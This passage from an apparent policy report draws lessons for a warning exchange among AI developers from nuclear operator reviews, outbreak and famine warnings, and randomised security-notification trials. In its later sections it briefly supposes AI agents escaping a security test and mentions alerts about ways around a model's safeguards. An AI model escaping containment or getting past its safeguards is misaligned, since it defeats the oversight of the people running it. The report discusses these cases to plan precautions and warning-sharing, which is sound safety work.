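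The system worked better at other plants. In spring 2001, workers at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina, found a more dangerous type of crack that could make a nozzle break off. The NRC asked other plants to check for it, and by the end of November inspections had found cracked nozzles at every Babcock & Wilcox reactor except Davis-Besse. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to delay its inspection until the plant refuelled the following spring. The NRC began to prepare an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December, but then let it run until 16 February 2002 with extra precautions. The resulting inspection led workers to the cavity.

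The warning system therefore led to the discovery before the liner broke, but the discovery came years late and depended partly on luck. The NRC later fined the plant's operator more than $5 million.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, operators outside the United States also saw their interests as shared. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in May 1989 because, according to WANO's *Our history*, Chernobyl had shown that an event at one plant affected every plant.

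Until the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, WANO asked much less of its members than INPO did. NS Energy reported that WANO then began holding its mandatory reviews every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up visit halfway through. This cut the longest wait between visits from six years to two, so a plant has less time to neglect a recommendation before reviewers return. WANO (2015) recorded that members voted unanimously for the package of reforms from its post-Fukushima commission. WANO also listed early notification of events among 12 projects for more than 460 member plants.

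Members accepted closer scrutiny after Fukushima, but more frequent visits don't show whether they report a larger share of what goes wrong. When NS Energy described WANO's expanded membership, it still included no reactor designers except one that also ran a reprocessing plant. At Three Mile Island, the designer had failed to pass on the warnings. WANO doesn't evaluate plant designs or recommend changes to them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on*, though its reviewers now take design into account.

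### What AI developers share with nuclear operators

Frontier AI developers are few, and their systems are similar enough that one firm's near miss may foreshadow another's accident, as Davis-Besse's did in 1977. Developers also operate the systems they design, so an internal warning doesn't have to reach a separate company to be acted on, as the Babcock & Wilcox memo did. Businesses that build on a developer's model are more like the power companies, because they depend on the designer to tell them about faults.

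It is less clear that AI developers suffer from each other's failures as nuclear companies do. A disaster that led governments to restrict every developer would hurt them all, but after a smaller failure, customers can switch to a rival. Most American power companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they had little chance to win customers from a competitor in trouble. Shared reputation is therefore probably a weaker motive for AI developers, especially for reporting near misses, which rarely threaten the whole industry.

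AI developers would also be under less pressure to follow a recommendation. No American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, so a developer that ignored a warning would not face the kind of shutdown order that the NRC began preparing for Davis-Besse. A common insurer could put some pressure on developers by basing premiums on their safety ratings, but competitors would first have to agree to fund one and accept its ratings. INPO borrows many of its expert reviewers from other power companies, but reviewers from a rival AI developer might learn trade secrets. The developers' main joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, also argues publicly about what regulation should require, which INPO avoids.

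INPO's timetable would not suit AI either. An inspector who returns to a reactor after two years finds mostly the same equipment, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times in that time. Reviewers would have to test each important release or work inside the company continuously.

Checking a particular fix may be easier for AI models than for reactors, though. If an alert describes a way around a model's safeguards, a reviewer can try it on the recipient's model hundreds of times in an afternoon, whereas checking a reactor may mean waiting for a shutdown. These tests would be much better evidence than the paperwork that satisfied Davis-Besse's auditors. They would not prove that the weakness was gone, because a slightly different attack might still work.

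## Outbreak and famine warnings: how long action takes

Aviation and nuclear power offer good evidence on whether people act on warnings, but little on how quickly. Public health offers more evidence on timing, because researchers have dated the stages of hundreds of outbreaks. Famine forecasters can often give months of notice, so famines show what happens when funding arrives late despite an early warning.

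### Who must tell whom

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules on how countries share news of dangerous outbreaks, through a shared channel run by the World Health Organization (WHO). They cover 196 states, and the latest version took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

A clinic or laboratory reports an event to local health officials, who tell the national authorities. The national authorities then ask four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread to other countries, and could it lead other countries to restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO through an office called its National IHR Focal Point. For a few diseases, including smallpox, the government must report even a single case.

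The amended text, published by the Council of the European Union, gives governments 24 hours after assessing an event to notify WHO. A government could therefore meet the deadline even if a hospital took a month to notice the outbreak. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the health department also has to approve a notice before it goes to WHO, ideally within the same 24 hours.

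WHO passes warnings to other governments and publishes some of them as Disease Outbreak News. It can't fine a government that stays silent, but it can ask the government whether reports from other sources are true. Several networks collect such reports, so WHO may learn of an outbreak even if the government hides it. ProMED relies on experts who review news stories, official statements and messages from local observers. Canada's GPHIN gathers online news in nine languages, and HealthMap does similar work, largely with software.

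### How long outbreaks take to surface

Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, measured how long outbreaks between 1996 and 2009 took to be discovered and made public. They started with WHO's published outbreak reports. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, the sample was 398 confirmed outbreaks, and the researchers could establish a start date for 281. Cholera accounted for 29% of the outbreaks, and 53% were in Africa. The median outbreak took 23 days to discover and 32 days to reach the public.

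Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the data to 347 outbreaks. They dated the start of an outbreak from the first known symptoms or medical visit, and discovery from the first recorded sign of it, such as a laboratory result or an official alert. The median time from the start was

- 20 days to discovery,
- 32 days to the first public announcement,
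- 36 days to laboratory confirmation, and
- 49 days to a report by WHO.

Waiting for WHO's report instead of acting on the first announcement would typically have delayed a response by more than two weeks. But the first announcement often came before a laboratory had confirmed the disease, so acting on it meant relying on weaker evidence.

Delays shrank over the period, although it isn't clear that the IHR caused this. The current regulations took effect in June 2007. Kluberg and colleagues found that outbreaks were discovered faster after that date, but the difference was even larger when they split the data at June 2005, two years before the rules applied. Time to public announcement did not change significantly after 2007, which is discouraging because the rules were meant to get governments to share news of outbreaks.

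These studies cover only outbreaks that WHO eventually reported, so they leave out any that stayed hidden. They also track each outbreak only up to its announcement. In MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, a researcher on the 2010 study acknowledged that nobody had yet proved that faster detection improves outcomes.

The 2009 swine flu pandemic illustrates why pooled early-warning reporting might not lead to a timely response. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* estimated that more urgent testing of samples from California could have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. By then the virus had spread throughout Mexico and the United States, helped by Easter travel, so the extra week would probably not have been enough to contain it.

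### The 7-1-7 target

A newer measure, 7-1-7, includes the response. It sets a target of seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the health authority responsible, and seven more days to complete the early response. An early response has seven parts:

- start an investigation,
- assess the risk,
- confirm the cause in a laboratory,
- begin treatment and infection control in health facilities,
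- begin protective measures in the community,
- begin informing the public, and
- set up a body to coordinate the work.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) tested the target on 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Officials reconstructed the dates from records and identified what had slowed or helped them. Thailand later applied the target nationally, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1,435 events there between January 2024 and June 2025.

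| Share of events meeting the target | Five countries | Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response completed within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

In the five countries, officials took at least one response action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but completed all the actions within a week in only 49%. Measuring only the time to the first action would have made the response look much faster than it was. An AI exchange would have the same problem if it counted recipients as having responded once they opened an investigation.

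If the three steps were independent, multiplying their success rates, as in the chain at the beginning of this report, would give the share of events that met every target. That would be about 19%, but the actual share was 27%. Events that went well at one step may have been more likely to go well at the others, although with 41 events the difference could be chance.

The five-country results varied a lot by disease. Officials met all three targets in six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, a group of dangerous diseases that includes Lassa fever. They did so in none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles, for which the median response took 31 days. People may act faster when a danger is frightening, even if a more familiar one also does serious harm.

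Officials listed 41 obstacles to timely detection, the most common of which was that health workers didn't suspect the disease (12). Of the 32 obstacles to notification, the most common was that whoever found the outbreak didn't tell the right authority (seven). Of the 56 obstacles to response, the most common was a lack of money or other resources to get started (nine), followed by slow laboratory results and shortages of supplies such as vaccines and protective equipment. Most of the obstacles to detection were in clinics and communities, while local and regional health offices accounted for the largest share of the obstacles to notification and response.

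In Thailand, by contrast, the most common obstacle was that patients waited too long to seek care, followed by poor coordination between health agencies. Only three of the 297 obstacles to response involved a lack of money or resources to get started, so a fund that would help Nigeria a great deal might do little in Thailand.

Neither set of results is representative of how countries perform. The five governments chose their events deliberately and assessed their own work. Thailand included every event that met its national criteria, but two-thirds of these involved a single patient, and the 50% figure is based on only the 827 events that had all the dates needed to check the full target. If none of the other events met the target, the share across all events would be 29%.

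Several of the seven actions count as complete once they have begun, so a response can meet the target before the outbreak is under control. Bochner and colleagues listed the link between speed and deaths or illness as a question for future research.

### Ebola in 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with a child in rural Guinea in December 2013. Health workers did not initially diagnose the first cases, and Kluberg and colleagues note that the government took several months to recognise the outbreak. The 7-1-7 target would have allowed it a week. During those months, the virus reached Conakry, the capital.

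WHO publicly reported the Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014, when Guinea had counted 49 cases. On 31 March, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the spread unprecedented, and in June it warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after its first report, by which time there were more than 1,700 cases. Most large-scale foreign help came after the declaration, and more than 11,000 people eventually died.

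The warning had reached everyone who could have helped by the end of March. The delay after that was longer than the delay in finding the outbreak. We can't tell how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, since a declaration alone doesn't supply doctors or hospital beds. Part of the hesitation may have been reasonable, because earlier Ebola outbreaks had been much smaller and had ended within months, and in April there was a real chance that this one would too.

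### Why governments keep quiet

A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists, exports and investment. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa quickly identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and told the world, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. AI developers that disclose a failure may face similar damage to their business.

This shows that reporting can be costly, but South Africa did report. Evidence that the cost stops governments from reporting is harder to find, because an official who hides an outbreak for economic reasons is unlikely to write that down. Bochner and colleagues' list of obstacles does not include fear of losing trade, but the officials who supplied the list were judging their own governments.

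The best-known case is SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. China told WHO about 300 cases on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun 87 days earlier, on 16 November 2002. In *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues (2014) report that SARS eventually infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries and cost an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion. China may have delayed reporting for political and economic reasons, and doctors also needed time to understand a new disease.

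McAlarnen and colleagues found shorter reporting delays in countries with a freer press and more internet use. This fits the inequality at the start of this report, in which a firm has more reason to disclose an incident if the news is likely to get out anyway. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and have better hospitals, which could shorten delays without any change in officials' motives.

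The delay between discovering an outbreak and announcing it is a closer measure of concealment, because it can't result from failing to notice the outbreak. Kluberg and colleagues sorted outbreaks into four groups by how democratic the country was. In the most democratic group, the median times to discovery and announcement were 17 and 23 days, a gap of six days. In the least democratic group, they were 10 and 32.5 days, a gap of 22.5 days. The groups in between had gaps of 8.5 and 12 days. These differences between medians only roughly measure the delay in a typical outbreak, and the researchers saw no noteworthy trend across the groups. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if less accountable governments hold back news.

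A hotel with an outbreak could lose guests, so Thailand's hotels provide a small test of whether that fear leads to concealment. Only two of the eight hotel events with a recorded response met the seven-day target, and most of the 39 hotel events lacked the dates to check. But when officials recorded the dates, they notified the authorities on time in 75% of hotel events, slightly more often than in events overall. This is some evidence against concealment, though the data would not include an outbreak that a hotel successfully hid.

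Fear of losses probably delays some reports, but nobody has a good estimate of how many or by how long. The Ebola case suggests that the response could come months late even if every government reported promptly.

### Somalia in 2011 and 2017

Famine develops slowly enough for forecasters to follow it through rainfall, harvests and food prices. The US government set up the main American forecaster, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), in the 1980s. FEWS NET and a United Nations food-security unit worked together on Somalia, and warned from late 2010 that drought was making hunger there much worse. In March 2011 they warned that famine was possible if the spring rains failed. The rains failed, and the UN declared famine in two southern regions on 20 July.

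Most of the money arrived after the declaration. Aid that follows a declaration is bound to be late, because the UN's definition of famine requires at least two deaths per 10,000 people each day, along with extreme food shortages and widespread child malnutrition. Researchers later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people, roughly half of them young children.

In January 2017, after another long drought, FEWS NET again warned that Somalia could face famine. This time donors committed large sums within a few months, and aid agencies greatly expanded their work. Many people still died of hunger and disease, but the UN never declared a famine.

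Better forecasting explains little of the difference. The 2011 warnings were right about the country, the danger and the condition that would cause it, and they came months in advance.

Better access explains more. In 2011, the armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of the famine area and had banned the UN's World Food Programme. Aid organisations also feared prosecution under American law on support for terrorism if supplies fell into the group's hands. By 2017, al-Shabaab had lost many of the main towns, so hungry people could reach places where agencies worked. Agencies had also become better at sending cash to people's phones.

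Donors' memories of 2011 probably mattered too, since officials who had seen the result of waiting could be criticised for waiting again. Food prices also complicate the comparison. They were very high worldwide in 2011, so a similar drought did more damage to what families could afford. With only two cases, we can't say how much each factor contributed. But the warnings were good both times, so something else must explain most of the difference in the response.

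### FEWS NET since 2025

FEWS NET stopped work in early 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid. It had been forecasting food crises up to eight months ahead in more than 30 countries, according to Kent's CNN report, *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*. NPR (2025) reported that the website came back at the end of June, with full coverage planned for October. According to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*, management was to move from USAID, the foreign-aid agency the administration was closing, to the State Department.

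By June 2026 FEWS NET was publishing forecasts again. Its *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026) projected that 20 to 21 million people in Sudan would need food aid that December. But NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reported that in August, Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen disappeared from a regular briefing on the countries with the greatest needs. Somalia's page had not been updated since early summer. On 31 August the State Department said reporting on all three countries would resume in September.

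The US had already cut its aid to each of these countries. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who now leads the charity Refugees International, told NPR that the government didn't want its own system to document the damage. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. The choice of countries makes Konyndyk's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

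The main user of FEWS NET's warnings also funded them and could shut them off. The UN has its own system for classifying food crises, but experts who spoke to NPR considered FEWS NET's data better, and governments are often reluctant to accept that they have a famine. A shared warning channel for AI that relied on one company or government for its budget could be shut off in the same way, and the risk would be greatest when its warnings embarrassed its funder.

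Somalia also shows that restoring the forecasts would not be enough. NPR reported that 6.5 million people there, about a third of the population, were facing acute hunger. The US had frozen nearly all its humanitarian aid to the country in January 2026, after accusing Somali officials of seizing food aid and destroying a warehouse. Konyndyk said that the World Food Programme had used American money to help feed about two million Somalis a month, and was now reaching 350,000 with half rations.

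### When a warning is strong enough to act on

Donors who wait for a famine declaration are waiting for near certainty. A simple calculation, known as the cost-loss rule, shows when that is a mistake. Let p be the probability of the harm, K the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would prevent. Acting costs K whether or not the harm was coming. Doing nothing costs L if the harm comes and nothing if it doesn't, or pL on average. It is therefore better to act when

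pL > K, or equivalently p > K/L.

With a cost of 5 and a loss of 50, the threshold is 5/50, so it is worth acting on any probability above 10%.

Most of these actions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose a donor receives ten warnings, each with a 20% chance of coming true. Acting on all ten costs 50. Ignoring them all would cost 100 on average, since two of the disasters would be expected to happen. The donor is right to act every time, even though about eight of the ten warnings are false alarms. It would do worse if it responded to those false alarms by demanding stronger evidence next time.

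Waiting for more information can still make sense if the delay does little harm. Suppose a warning has a 20% chance of coming true, the loss would be 50, and acting costs 5. Acting now prevents an average loss of 10, for a net gain of 5. If the donor could wait until it was certain and still prevent the whole loss, it would pay only in the 20% of cases that turned out to be real. The average gain would be 20% of 45, or 9, so it should wait. But if the delay meant that it could prevent only 20 of the 50, the average gain would fall to 20% of 15, or 3, and it should act now. The case for acting early therefore depends on how much of the harm becomes unavoidable while people wait. In a famine, a great deal does, because food takes months to buy and ship and deaths can't be reversed.

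The rule also helps explain why officials hesitate. An official who acts on a false alarm may be blamed for wasting money. If the official counts that blame as a cost of 10 units, acting costs 5 + 10(1 − p) on average, since the blame comes only when the alarm is false. This raises the threshold from 10% to 25%. Donors are also spending their own money to protect someone else. Even without the risk of blame, a donor that cares about only a fifth of the loss would want a probability of at least 50% before acting.

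The calculation assumes the probabilities are about right, but they are hard to check once people act on them. If donors respond to a warning and no famine follows, the warning may have been wrong or the response may have worked. Somalia in 2017 would count as a false alarm in a simple tally, although aid may well have prevented a famine.

False alarms also take up attention, especially near the start of the chain. In South Sudan, health authorities received 414,057 reports of possible events after August 2023, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*. They verified 7% of them and confirmed nine outbreaks. No country could launch a full response to every one of those reports, so it makes sense to start with steps that take little effort, such as phoning a clinic. Even a tiny chance of an outbreak can justify a phone call, while closing a market needs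 much stronger evidence.

### Deciding before the warning arrives

Donors and aid agencies can avoid hesitation by agreeing beforehand on a trigger, such as a rainfall forecast below a certain level, along with the sum it will release and what the money will buy. When a forecast meets the trigger, the decision to act and the funding are already in place. If the parties choose the trigger using the cost-loss rule, they also accept in advance that some payments will turn out to be unnecessary, which makes it harder to blame an official for them later.

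Nigeria did part of this for disease by setting up a standing fund for early outbreak investigations, so that teams no longer had to wait for money. Bochner and colleagues cite an evaluation by Dada and colleagues (2022), in which the median time to respond fell from six days to two after the fund began. This is encouraging, since lack of money was the most common obstacle to response in the five-country study. However, other improvements over the same period might have contributed, and investigation is only the first part of a response.

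A badly chosen trigger can cause delay instead. In 2017 the World Bank set up an insurance scheme to pay poor countries during a pandemic, but only after an outbreak had lasted 12 weeks and caused a set number of deaths across several countries. The scheme had not paid out for COVID-19 by the time WHO called the disease a pandemic in March 2020. Investors wanted to pay only for a real pandemic, and the conditions that ensured this also ruled out an early payment.

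AI developers could set triggers for their own precautions, much as some governments set deadlines for fixing known software flaws. For example, a developer could commit to suspending a type of security test for two days whenever another firm warns that its agents have escaped from a similar one, while engineers check for the same weakness. If an escape would do ten times as much harm as the suspension, the developer should suspend testing even when it thinks there is only a 15% chance that it has the weakness. It should also expect to find nothing wrong about 85% of the time, and its managers would need to agree beforehand not to drop the policy for that reason.

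## Security warnings tested in experiments

Computer security researchers can test whether warnings make a difference by withholding them from some recipients, which nobody could have done with famine warnings to Somalia's donors. They scan the internet for machines with a particular weakness, warn a randomly chosen group of owners, and leave the rest unwarned for a time. Then they scan again to see who has fixed the problem, so the result doesn't depend on owners replying or describing their own behaviour honestly. Because the warned group is chosen at random, a large difference between the groups is very probably due to the warning.

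These trials begin after someone has found the weakness, so they test only the later steps between event and action. In most of them, the researchers wrote to owners directly. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016), in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, noted that internet operators widely consider sharing incident data important, but that little work had measured its benefits.

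### How much difference a warning makes

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, studied websites that were spreading malicious software, using two months of public reports to StopBadware, a non-profit organisation. One day after a detailed notice was sent, 32% of sites were clean, compared with 13% of sites without any notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%.

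Most of the 62% would therefore have been clean by then anyway. If w is the share of warned owners who fix a problem and u is the share of unwarned owners who do, the warning accounts for

(w − u) / w

of the repairs among those warned. That comes to 59% of the repairs after one day, but only 27% after 16 days. Much of the benefit was speed.

A larger trial followed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014 and received heavy news coverage. Later that month, researchers found more than 200,000 vulnerable servers that operators could probably have patched. They randomly split about 4,600 contact addresses for these servers into two groups and emailed one group on 28 April and the other on 7 May. The emails listed the vulnerable machines and linked to a repair guide.

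After one day, 20.6% of the group emailed first had begun to patch, compared with 10.8% of the group still waiting for its emails. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The second group caught up once it was warned too, and both levelled off at around 57%. A direct alert can evidently help even after three weeks of publicity, although these operators were by definition slow to react to the news.

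The table compares these results with those of later trials. The last column applies the formula above.

| Problem and year of trial | Time since warning | Fixed, warned | Fixed, unwarned | Share of repairs due to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software, 2011 | 1 day | 32% | 13% | 59% |
| Malicious software, 2011 | 16 days | 62% | 45% | 27% |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 1 day | 20.6% | 10.8% | 48% |
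| Heartbleed, 2014 | 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 32% |
| Known WordPress flaws, 2016 | 33 days | 25.8% | 23.3% | 10% |
| Flaws specific to one site, 2016 | 33 days | 12.6% | 2.2% | 83% |
| Exposed source code, 2017 | 6 weeks | 24.1% | 13.0% | 46% |
| Known WordPress flaws, 2017 | 6 weeks | 16.5% | 14.2% | 14% |
| Privacy settings, published 2021 | End of trial | 56.6% | 9.2% | 84% |

The two 2016 results come from one trial of 44,790 websites, and the contrast between them is the most useful finding for AI. Most of the sites ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. An update already existed, and many owners installed it without being warned. The other 925 sites had flaws in their own pages that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The owners apparently didn't know about these flaws, and somebody had to write a fix for each one. Far fewer owners fixed them,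 but nearly all of those who did seem to have acted because of the warning.

In *Errata Slip*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues give corrected gains in the repair rate of the WordPress sites of 7.7% to 13.8%, depending on whom they contacted. These gains are relative to the unwarned group's rate, so the largest amounts to only about three more repaired sites per hundred.

The figure for site-specific flaws is also slightly too high. Nine warned sites had the same faulty component from an outside supplier, and all nine became safe when it was repaired. None of the unwarned sites happened to use it. Leaving those nine out lowers the repair rate among warned sites from 12.6% to 11.5%, which is still about five times the unwarned rate. The shared component also shows how one recipient can protect several others by passing a warning to a supplier.

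### Patching too late or only in part

Even a response within a day may be too slow. On the networks that the Heartbleed researchers monitored, the first attack came less than 22 hours after the flaw became public. *Didn't You Hear Me?*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, mentions a 2014 flaw in Drupal, another program for building websites, that attackers used to gain hidden access to thousands of machines within seven hours of the announcement. Almost 80% of the operators warned about Heartbleed hadn't begun to patch one day after the email. The best time to warn them would have been before the flaw became public.

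Some of the repairs were also incomplete. The Heartbleed researchers counted an operator as having begun repairs when one machine on its list was safe, even if it had hundreds more. Patching stopped further leaks but did not replace encryption keys that attackers might already have stolen. Among popular websites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% of servers had the patch within a month, but only about 10% of sites had replaced the certificates that vouch for their keys. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% kept the same key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

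*Remedying Web Hijacking* describes a similar problem among site owners who asked Google to confirm that their hacked sites were clean. By their first request, 80% had removed the visible symptoms. But many hadn't fixed the original weakness, and attackers compromised more than 12% of the sites again within 30 days. As with the misleading light at Three Mile Island, someone who checked only whether the owners had acted could have thought the problem was fixed.

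### Where warnings get lost

In 2017, Stock and colleagues warned the owners of more than 20,000 websites and tried to find out why so few fixed them. One group received an email with a link to a detailed report and an image that loaded when the recipient opened the message. This let the researchers track whether recipients opened the email and then viewed the report.

| Stage | Exposed source code | WordPress flaws |
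|---|---|---|
| Sites warned | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Opened the email | 490 | 642 |
| Opened the email and then the report | 129 | 96 |
| Fixed the site after opening both | 96 | 32 |

More warnings failed before the email was opened than at any later stage, although some people probably read it without loading the image used to record opens. None of the standard addresses the researchers tried, such as "security@", worked for about one site in seven. In the first round, 85% of the emails to "security@" bounced. Spam filters probably stopped many more emails. Recipients opened about 10% of the emails sent to Google's mail servers, compared with 37% or more elsewhere.

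People who opened the email still had to decide whether to trust it. Several told the researchers they had taken it for a scam, and one American had never heard of the German university that sent it. Security training teaches people not to click on links from strangers, so a careful owner had good reason to ignore the linked report. The email alone was enough for some owners. Among owners of sites with exposed source code who opened the email but not the report, 24% fixed the problem, compared with 13% in the unwarned group.

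The type of problem mattered most after owners had read the report. About three-quarters of owners who read a report about exposed source code fixed it, but only a third of those who read about WordPress flaws did. The researchers wrote to 360 owners who had read the WordPress report without acting on it. Only 15 replied, and six of them didn't think a repair was necessary. Others feared that an update would break other parts of the site, or weren't involved in running it, and one had forgotten.

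In the survey, 53% of respondents also had only one person to handle security problems, and 5% had nobody. Most respondents had already fixed their sites, so staffing overall may well be worse.

A warning could work even when the recipient never replied. After the first round of Heartbleed emails, 77% of contacts never replied, but 59% of those had begun to patch within three weeks. Before the second group received its emails, the silent contacts in the first group had patched significantly more often than the still unwarned second group. ASRS, the American aviation system, got no reply to 58% of its alerts. The Heartbleed result makes it more plausible that some of those recipients acted too, although aviation hazards often take more work to fix than a software flaw.

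Intermediaries also lost warnings. In the 2016 trial, researchers sent some of the warnings through national computer emergency teams, which exist partly to pass on such information. Of the 20 teams, 18 reacted to the email, but nobody opened any of the reports for ten of those 18, which suggests that those ten never forwarded the warnings. One of the larger teams sent out warnings only on Mondays, so a warning that arrived on Thursday waited four days. Website hosting companies were no more reliable, and the five responsible for the most vulnerable sites opened no reports.

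A closed community of vetted network operators did much better. About half of the reports on site-specific flaws that anyone opened through such an intermediary had gone through this community. This is encouraging for an AI exchange, whose members would know one another, but it's only one community, and its members may have been unusually diligent.

### Which changes to a warning help

Security warnings work better when they are detailed. Vasek and Moore found that notices with a minimal description of the malicious software worked about as well as no notice. Stock and colleagues report that Li, Durumeric and colleagues also got better results from more detailed messages in *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016). AI developers that remove identifying details from an alert therefore risk making it useless.

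Clear instructions can matter more than pressure. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an internet provider cuts off a vulnerable machine until its owner repairs it. In another trial, the Dutch provider KPN did this to customers with infected household devices. Customers who were cut off with KPN's usual message stayed infected about as long as customers who were left alone. When researchers rewrote the message to explain each step in plain language, customers removed the infection significantly faster.

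Evidence is mixed on whether the sender's reputation affects how people respond to a warning. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* describes a randomised trial in which owners of infected websites received abuse reports from an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. The researchers found no evidence that reports from better-known senders got better results. However, 14 people in the 2017 survey complained that they didn't know or trust the sender. People may say that reputation matters but still act on a warning if they can check it themselves.

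*Effective Notification Campaigns* (Maass, 2021) compared senders, wording and delivery methods for warnings to website owners in one trial. The owners' websites were sending visitors' data to Google Analytics, a service that measures web traffic, without a required privacy setting. After the first message went out to the other owners, 7% of those who received no warning had fixed the setting.

| What varied | Version | Fixed after the first message |
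|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Email | 34% |
| Delivery | Letter | 44% |
| Sender | Computer science researchers | 39% |
| Sender | Private citizen | 40% |
| Sender | Law researchers | 45% |
| Wording | Privacy concern | 30% |
| Wording | Breach of data protection law | 43% |
| Wording | Breach of the law, with a possible fine | 50% |

Wording made the largest difference, while the differences between senders could have been due to chance. Changing several features of a message at once had a larger effect. An email from computer scientists about privacy got 18% of owners to act, while a letter from law researchers that mentioned a fine got 61% to act. By the end of the trial, the figures for a similar pair of messages were 34% and 76%.

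*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports an earlier trial with 1,359 German website operators, in which letters also worked better than emails. But letters cost more. Legal threats can also do harm. *Is Personalization Worth It?* (Kriecherbauer, Schwank and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study in which two universities sent emails that cited the law and set a deadline, and some website owners paid for legal advice as a result.

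Kriecherbauer and colleagues tried a gentler approach with German fitness bloggers, addressing some by name and mentioning their latest post. Seven of the 40 bloggers who got a personal email fixed the problem, compared with eight of the 39 who got a standard one. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but the results give no reason to spend time on personal messages. Some bloggers who replied denied there was a problem, and others said they lacked the resources to fix it.

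Reminders help up to a point. In the 2017 trial, warned sites with exposed source code were 7 percentage points ahead of unwarned ones after two weeks. After a reminder, the lead grew to 11 points over the next two weeks, but a second reminder added nothing. Vasek and Moore also found no benefit in a second notice from a different source. An exchange would probably do better to send one good alert and one reminder than several alerts.

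No trials of this kind seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding the right contacts and warning large numbers of them as difficult.

### CISA's warnings and deadlines

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends similar warnings as part of its normal work. In 2023 it began a pilot that scans for flaws commonly used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. CISA reported sending 1,754 warnings about vulnerable devices that year. Owners then patched, otherwise protected or disconnected 852 of the devices (49%).

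CISA had no unwarned comparison group, so we can't tell how many of those repairs its warnings caused. In the trials above, the share of unwarned owners who acted ranged from 2% to 45%. CISA's warnings account for about 80% of the repairs if 10% of recipients would have acted anyway, but only 8% if 45% would have.

CISA also keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. In November 2021 it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws on the list by set dates, normally within two weeks for newer flaws and six months for older ones. Other organisations can use the list but don't have to follow the deadlines.

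In 2023, CISA said that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than unlisted ones. Bitsight, a company that scans organisations' internet-facing systems, estimated in 2024 that, across all kinds of organisation, the median listed flaw took about six months to fix and the median unlisted flaw about 20 months. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the list, because it includes only flaws that attackers are using. Owners have more reason to fix these quickly, and software makers and the press also publicise them.

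It is fairer to compare how different organisations handle the same flaw, because only federal agencies have to meet the deadline. Bitsight found that federal agencies met the deadlines more often than other organisations. This is some evidence that a binding deadline helps, but agencies also get monitoring and technical help from CISA. A six-month median is still a poor result for flaws that criminals are already exploiting.

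### Would AI developers respond better?

Most warnings between AI developers should reach the right person and be read, because an exchange with six members can keep a current phone number for each security team, and members will recognise the sender. If every site owner in the 2017 trial had read the report and fixed the site as often as those who did read it, the repair rate would have been about 74% for exposed source code and 33% for WordPress flaws, instead of 24% and 16%. These estimates are probably too high, since people who read security reports are likely to be more conscientious than those who don't. Even so, reaching the right person seems to solve much of the problem when that person can easily make the fix, and much less of it when the fix is harder.

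AI failures are usually harder to fix than the WordPress flaws, for which an update already existed. The site-specific flaws of 2016 are a closer match, and only about one in eight warned owners had fixed them after a month. AI developers should do better because they have far more engineers than a typical website, but the comparison is a reason not to expect a fix within days.

AI developers can often take a temporary precaution sooner than they can make a permanent fix. For example, they can suspend a type of test or remove a model's access to the internet. CISA likewise counts a device as dealt with if the owner disconnects it. An alert could apply the finding that clear instructions help by recommending a specific precaution of this kind.

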